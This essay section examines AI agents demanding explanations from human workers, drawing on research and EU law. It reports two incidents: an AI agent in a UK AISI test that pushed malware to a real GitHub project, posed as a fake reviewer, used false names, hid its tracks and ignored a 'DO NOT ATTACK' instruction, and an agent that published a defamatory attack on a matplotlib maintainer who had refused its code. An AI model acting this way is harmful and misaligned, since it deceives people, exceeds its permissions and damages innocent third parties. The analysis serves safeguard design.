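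Another safeguard is to have each new rule expire, perhaps after six months, unless someone can show that it helps. That is difficult to show for a rule that works well, because nobody sees the failures it prevents. The marketplace could test the rule by dropping the check for a random tenth of deliveries and comparing the results. It would be wiser to try this with low-stakes deliveries, such as printer paper, than with vaccine.

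## When the one questioned is a person

The supplier's log may show that a dispatcher changed the van's route at 12:30, but not why. The clinic's agent could ask her by text message or phone. A program can easily meet a duty to reply within 15 minutes, but the dispatcher may struggle to because she has forty other vans to route, might not remember her reason, and could lose her job over her answer.

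She also has no contract with the clinic. The supplier owes the clinic an account of the delay, and she owes her employer an account of her work. Even if the clinic has lent its standing to its agent, the agent is entitled to demand an explanation from the supplier but not from her, unless her job includes answering customers. The agent may be free to send her a question, as any customer may ring the depot, but by default she does nothing wrong if she ignores it.

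### Reasons to let the agent ask

The person questioned may be the only one who knows what happened. Suppose a hospital called her at 12:25 to say that it had run out of vaccine during an outbreak, and she moved its order to the front without writing down the call. The log would contain only her instruction, so the clinic's agent couldn't learn about the hospital by questioning the delivery agent.

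If agents may question only other agents, their inquiries will tend to stop at the last agent before a person. The delivery agent followed a legitimate instruction, but it would be the only one in the chain that had to explain itself. The supplier might then rewrite the agent's rules after every delay while the depot kept promising the same van to two customers. A manager who doesn't want to discuss staffing might prefer this restriction.

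People can also get too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. If the supplier tells the clinic that "the dispatcher did it" and the clinic asks nothing more, both companies have judged her without hearing about the hospital, and a chance to answer would protect her from that.

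All this is a good case for somebody to ask her, but her manager could do that and pass on her answer. The case for letting the clinic's agent ask her directly is that a manager may leave out the embarrassing part or not reply until the next day, and the clinic needs to know within the hour whether its vaccine sat in a warm depot.

### Why the same question weighs more on a person

The agent has a timestamped record of every message. The dispatcher made perhaps 200 decisions that day, and the question reaches her three days later. She might say that she changed the route "around one" because of roadworks, then remember the hospital. In a dialogue game, the account-taker can hold a speaker to earlier statements, which is a fair way to test a program with a complete log. The same rule would treat the dispatcher's ordinary forgetting as a contradiction.

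The agent also doesn't get tired. It could ask the dispatcher the same question in twenty wordings, and people under sustained questioning sometimes agree to false statements. Drizin and Leo (2004), in *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*, collected 125 proven false confessions to American police. Where the length of the interrogation was known, the average was more than 16 hours. A dispatcher who can close a chat window is much safer than a suspect in a cell, but only if closing it has no consequences at work.

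Individually reasonable questions can add up to more than a person can bear. If sixty customers' agents each ask a worker about one delay a day, and each answer takes four minutes, she will spend four hours a day explaining her work instead of doing it, and people at those sixty companies may never notice.

Her answer could also get her sacked. The delivery agent owns nothing, so its supplier pays for what it admits, but she faces the consequences of her own admissions. The law's protection against self-incrimination applies mostly against the state. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), police officers had to answer questions or lose their jobs, and the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use the answers against them. That ruling would not stop a customer's software from sending a transcript to her boss.

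The true explanation may be private, too. Perhaps she was on the phone to her son's school and clicked on the wrong van. The clinic has good reason to learn that the change was a mistake, but not to learn about her son.

Some people will feel that nobody should have to justify herself to a machine, and this objection from dignity is harder to assess. Drivers already pick a reason for a late delivery from a menu on a screen, and few seem to find it degrading. The objection is stronger if the program judges the answer inadequate and asks again, because the person then has to satisfy a questioner that cannot be embarrassed about a rude question or ashamed of a wrong accusation.

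### When having to answer improves judgement

Psychologists have studied for decades what people do when they expect to justify themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this work in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that accountability often fails to improve thinking and sometimes makes it worse. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn of it before they have formed an opinion, and when the audience meets these conditions:

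- Its own views are unknown.
- It cares about accuracy.
- It cares about how people reached a decision more than about how the decision turned out.
- It is reasonably well informed.
- It has a legitimate reason for asking.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes an experiment that shows why timing and the audience's views matter. Participants wrote down their thoughts on controversial political issues. Some expected to justify their views to a liberal or a conservative, and others to somebody whose politics they didn't know. Among participants who had not yet committed to a position, those who knew the audience's politics shifted their views towards the audience's, while those who didn't know thought in more complex ways and considered objections. Participants who had stated a position before writing down their thoughts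 mostly looked for ways to defend it.

The clinic's agent does badly by these standards. It asks about a decision the dispatcher made three days ago, so she is likely to defend it. It asks because of an outcome, the van's late arrival. She also knows exactly what the clinic wants. She may learn to send the clinic's van first every time, even when a hospital needs the vaccine more.

The supplier could correct some of this by telling dispatchers in advance that they may have to explain any change to a medical delivery, and that they will be asked what they knew and whom they warned. A dispatcher would then have a reason to think about the clinic at 12:30, before she moves the van, instead of first hearing the questions on Friday, when she has a reason to think about her defence.

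Lerner and Tetlock conclude that the benefits of accountability may vanish or reverse if people consider the questions illegitimate. If so, an agent's standing affects how well people answer it, as well as whether it is entitled to an answer. A dispatcher who doubts that the clinic's software has the right to question her may give the shortest answer that will end the conversation. The research was about people answering to other people, though, and people may well judge the legitimacy of a machine differently.

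Cranefield and Oren treat excessive caution under accountability as a human weakness that a rational agent need not share. Here a person is giving the explanation, so the problem fully applies even on their view. A dispatcher who has to explain every change of route may stop making changes, including helpful ones.

### How people answer machines

Experiments on candour point in two directions. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had 239 people talk about their health and feelings to an animated interviewer. Some believed a person was operating it, and others believed it was fully automated. Those who thought it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. Observers also rated them as more willing to open up.

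*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) reports two experiments in which 866 people could earn money by misreporting coin tosses that nobody else had seen. They cheated about three times as much when they reported to a machine as when they reported to a person, whether or not the machine had human features. When participants could choose which to report to, the dishonest ones preferred the machine.

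The results are compatible. People seem to worry less about what a machine will think of them, which makes it easier to admit something shameful and also to lie for profit. The dispatcher might be more willing to admit to a program than to her manager that she was exhausted, provided her manager never sees the answer. If her bonus depends on having a good excuse, she might also be more willing to lie to the program.

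Many people don't mind being interviewed by a machine. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs whom a recruitment firm randomly assigned to a human or an AI interviewer. When the firm offered applicants a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. But talking about your strengths in a job interview is very different from explaining a spoiled delivery.

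A machine can also change what people remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of a robbery. One group then answered questions in a survey, another answered a scripted chatbot, and a third answered a chatbot built on a language model. A control group answered no questions. Several questions contained a false assumption, such as that the robbers had arrived by car.

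The chatbot built on a language model produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition, and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people in 36.4 per cent of their answers. A week later, the number of false memories had not fallen, and the chatbot's users were still more confident in theirs than the control group was in its own. The researchers had designed this chatbot to agree with participants' answers and build on them, so a neutral interviewer would probably produce fewer false memories. But agreeing with people is a common fault in language models, and designers often encourage it to make them polite.

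In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), the same group reported a further experiment with 180 people who had read an article. Some then read a summary of it, and others discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading summary increased false memories, and a misleading chatbot increased them significantly more, so the conversation itself apparently contributed to the effect.

The clinic's agent could easily make the same mistake. The question "Why did you send the van north after you saw the traffic warning?" assumes that she saw a warning. If she agrees in order to be helpful, and the agent replies that this fits its records, she may sincerely remember, and confidently report, a warning that never reached her. Asking "What did you know about the traffic at 12:30?" gets the same information with much less risk of creating a false memory.

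People seem to take blame from a machine especially badly. In *Critic, Compatriot, or Chump?* (2010), Groom, Chen and colleagues had people teach a robot their preferences. The robot performed poorly and then blamed the person, the team or itself. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them, and preferred the one that blamed itself to the other two.

An agent can also err by being too polite. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams studied robots that refuse improper commands. People liked a robot less when the force of its refusal didn't match the seriousness of the command, whether it was too polite or too harsh. With the dispatcher, the agent's safest course is to leave out reproach altogether. It needs to find out what happened, and a human can decide later whether anyone deserves criticism.

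### Two agents that put pressure on maintainers

In 2026, two AI agents pressured two maintainers of open-source projects who had not agreed to deal with them. Maintainers decide, often as unpaid volunteers, which proposed changes go into software that anyone may use.

The more serious case began in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

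The agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that an error in the instructions ruled out the intended route. The agent noticed that a machine in the network was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It searched the site, wrongly concluded that a project there was connected to the test, and proposed a change that contained malicious code.

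SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. The agent publicly denied the charge. According to AISI's technical report, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), the agent then used a second account to say that it had reviewed the code and found no malware. It planned the delay between the two messages so that the second would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

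The agent also emailed both maintainers under invented names. AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI also warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI was unsure at first whether the agent had understood that these people were real. Its researchers later tested how much that understanding would have mattered (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They went back to the moment before the agent submitted the code and added to its working summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then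 let the agent continue in a simulation with no internet access.

After about four additions, on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. A seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

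This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on an agent understanding the person it is dealing with well. If the clinic asked its agent whether it would be wrong to wear down a tired dispatcher, the agent might give an excellent answer, but the clinic would learn little about what the agent would do when it had a task to finish.

In the second case, in February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down. The project requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for every contribution. Shambaugh later explained that the maintainers had also set this task aside to give new programmers practice, and that he had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it.

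The agent responded with a public attack. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh recounts how the agent searched his record for evidence of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It blamed the refusal on insecurity and prejudice, and called for code to be judged on its merits. It later apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects.

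At first nobody knew who owned the agent. The operator eventually came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's explanation. The operator described the agent as a social experiment, and when it reported comments, usually replied with instructions like "you respond, dont ask me". A file that set the agent's personality included an instruction not to back down if it was right. The operator denied ordering or reading the attack, and left the agent running for six days after it. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the piece on its own, 20 per cent that the operator directed it, and 5 per cent that there was no agent.

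404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another such dispute, in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the volunteer editors who had banned it.

One agent wanted a person to approve malicious code, and the other wanted a decision reversed. Neither was strictly demanding an account, but both pressed a person to respond, as an agent with standing would. Cranefield and Oren find that definitions of accountability from several fields share five elements, most of which were missing in these two cases.

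| Element | Mythos 5 and the GitHub project | MJ Rathbun and matplotlib |
|---|---|---|
| Identified parties | The agent posed as several people | The agent was open about being an AI, but its owner was unknown |
| A matter on which one may question the other | None, since the project had no link to the test | The refusal of the agent's own code |
| A recognised duty to answer | None | At most a custom of giving reasons for a refusal |
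| A process for giving the account | False names, and a fake reviewer to rebut a warning | An accusation before a large audience, with no prior inquiry |
| Powers once the account is in | None, so the agent used deception | None, so the agent used publicity |

MJ Rathbun had the better case, since a contributor whose work has been refused can reasonably ask why, and the agent's operator could perhaps have lent it the standing to ask. But the agent already had an explanation, because its own post repeated the reason for the refusal. It objected to the project's rule itself, which is a matter for whoever makes the rules. It had no official power to punish anyone, and damaged a person's reputation instead. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post and not his.

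### What European law gives the person

European law already regulates much of what the clinic's agent might do to the dispatcher. It also creates several rights to an explanation, but in each case an organisation owes the explanation to a person. None of them entitles the operator of an AI agent to an explanation from someone like her.

| Rule | What the person gets | Who owes it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
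| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Information about the logic of important automated decisions, and a human to whom she can object | The organisation that decides | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act, disclosure | Notice that she is dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious | The system's provider | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, explanation | An explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about her | The organisation that uses the system | Originally 2 August 2026 |
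| AI Act, emotion recognition | Freedom from most systems that read emotions at work | Anyone who supplies or uses one | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Platform Work Directive | Reasons for automated decisions, and review by a human | The platform | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, the person affected can usually obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that that person is entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used her data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

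An earlier ruling could apply to the clinic. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German agency calculated people's credit scores and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the clinic's agent rates the dispatcher as at fault, and the supplier suspends her largely because of that rating, the clinic may have made an automated decision about her even though it never employed her.

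The GDPR also gives her some power to ask questions back. The agent's record of their conversation is personal data about her, so she can normally demand a copy and have mistakes corrected. A clinic that lets its agent question people will have to be ready to show them the agent's records.

The AI Act's right to an explanation covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many that employers use to monitor or evaluate workers. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems, in some cases until December 2027, and the right has little effect until those rules apply. A tool that only relays a customer's question about one delivery may not be high-risk at all.

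The ban on emotion recognition at work covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The clinic's agent therefore presumably isn't allowed to listen for nervousness when it phones the dispatcher at work. According to the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban doesn't extend to emotions inferred from written text, so an agent that questions her by chat could try to detect anxiety in her wording. This distinction between voice and text seems arbitrary.

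People who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers, have the most complete set of rights. Under the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, a platform may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or on their private conversations. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can get an explanation from a human contact, written reasons for the most serious decisions, and a reply within two weeks to a request for review.

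A dispatcher employed in the ordinary way has none of these rights, although a courier working from the same depot through an app might. The directive also binds the platform, not its customers. If a clinic's agent questions a courier directly, the courier's rights against the platform help only once the platform acts on the result.

### Safeguards for the person who answers

The dispatcher needs to know that the questioner is a machine, whom it represents, which delivery it is asking about, whether she has to answer, and who will see what she writes. MJ Rathbun was open about being an AI, but that was of little use to Shambaugh while nobody could find its owner. If people lie more readily to a machine, disclosure makes their answers less reliable. But Cohn and colleagues found that human features did not reduce the cheating, so the clinic would probably gain nothing by giving its agent a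 human manner.

She also needs a way to check the disclosure. The accounts that praised the malicious code on GitHub appeared to belong to independent people. The supplier could route every customer's question through its own system and block any agent without a valid credential. It could then also count the questions and cap them at, say, three per delivery.

The protection with the fewest drawbacks is to limit what the agent may ask. For the late vaccine, it could ask what she knew at 12:30, what she decided and whom she told. A contract could exclude her health, her family and her other mistakes, and let her give "personal reasons" as a complete answer. The clinic would occasionally miss something useful, such as a dispatcher who is too ill to work safely, but her employer is in a better position to deal with that.

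When the clinic's agent questions a program that may be lying, it does better to hear the program's account before revealing any evidence. But if it withholds the log from a person, the conversation becomes a memory test. A reasonable compromise is to let her describe the decision in her own words, then show her the log and let her correct herself. The agent should keep both versions and treat neither as proof of dishonesty.

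A right to decline goes further, but it need not deprive the clinic of the facts it wanted from her. The supplier still owes an explanation, and can meet that duty by having a manager talk to her. Her refusal should therefore not count against her, though the supplier's failure to provide any explanation still counts against the supplier. This works only if the supplier can't punish her for refusing to talk to a customer's software.

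Some people will want to give their answers to a human, and the agent can't be trusted to notice when that is necessary. Shapira and colleagues place the agents they tested at the second level of an autonomy scale that runs from zero to five. Such agents can carry out well-defined tasks, but they don't reliably recognise when a situation exceeds their competence, as the next level requires. The dispatcher should therefore be able to end the conversation and call in a human herself, with one message. American law has a precedent for bringing in help. Since *NLRB v. J. Weingarten* (1975), unionised employees have been able to ask for a representative at an interview they reasonably believe could lead to discipline.

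Defining a penalty is much harder than promising that the agent will impose none. The clinic's agent can't dismiss the dispatcher, but it could give her a poor rating, copy her manager into its messages or publish a post about her. It could also cancel orders whenever her name comes up, which her employer would soon notice. The rule should cover all of these and require a human to decide on anything aimed at her, while leaving the clinic free to claim a refund from the supplier or buy elsewhere.

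An instruction won't be enough to enforce this. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even though its own summary included an instruction not to. The program that talks to the dispatcher should have no means of opening accounts, publishing anything or writing to third parties, so that it can't punish her, whatever its reasons. The same limits would have prevented nearly everything MJ Rathbun did to Shambaugh, but they would also have prevented the agent from running a blog, which its operator wanted it to do.

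An appeal has to reach a human who can change the result and who sees the whole exchange, including the agent's questions. Without the questions, a reviewer can't tell whether she volunteered that she had seen a traffic warning or merely agreed with a leading question. The platform directive's two weeks seem a sensible maximum, and the supplier should not discipline her in the meantime. A reviewer with hundreds of cases may still approve whatever the agent concluded, so the supplier should check how often appeals succeed. A success rate of zero most likely means that nobody is reading them.

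Correcting the clinic's own record may not be enough, because other systems may already have copied the mistake. Shambaugh reports that while he was still dealing with the agent's accusations, the news site Ars Technica published an article about them that quoted him as writing things he never wrote. The site later admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations. If the clinic's agent shares its view of the dispatcher with other customers' agents on Tuesday, a successful appeal on Friday won't correct the copies they stored. The clinic can prevent this by leaving her name out of anything its agent passes on, since other customers need to know at most that the supplier's vans ran late.
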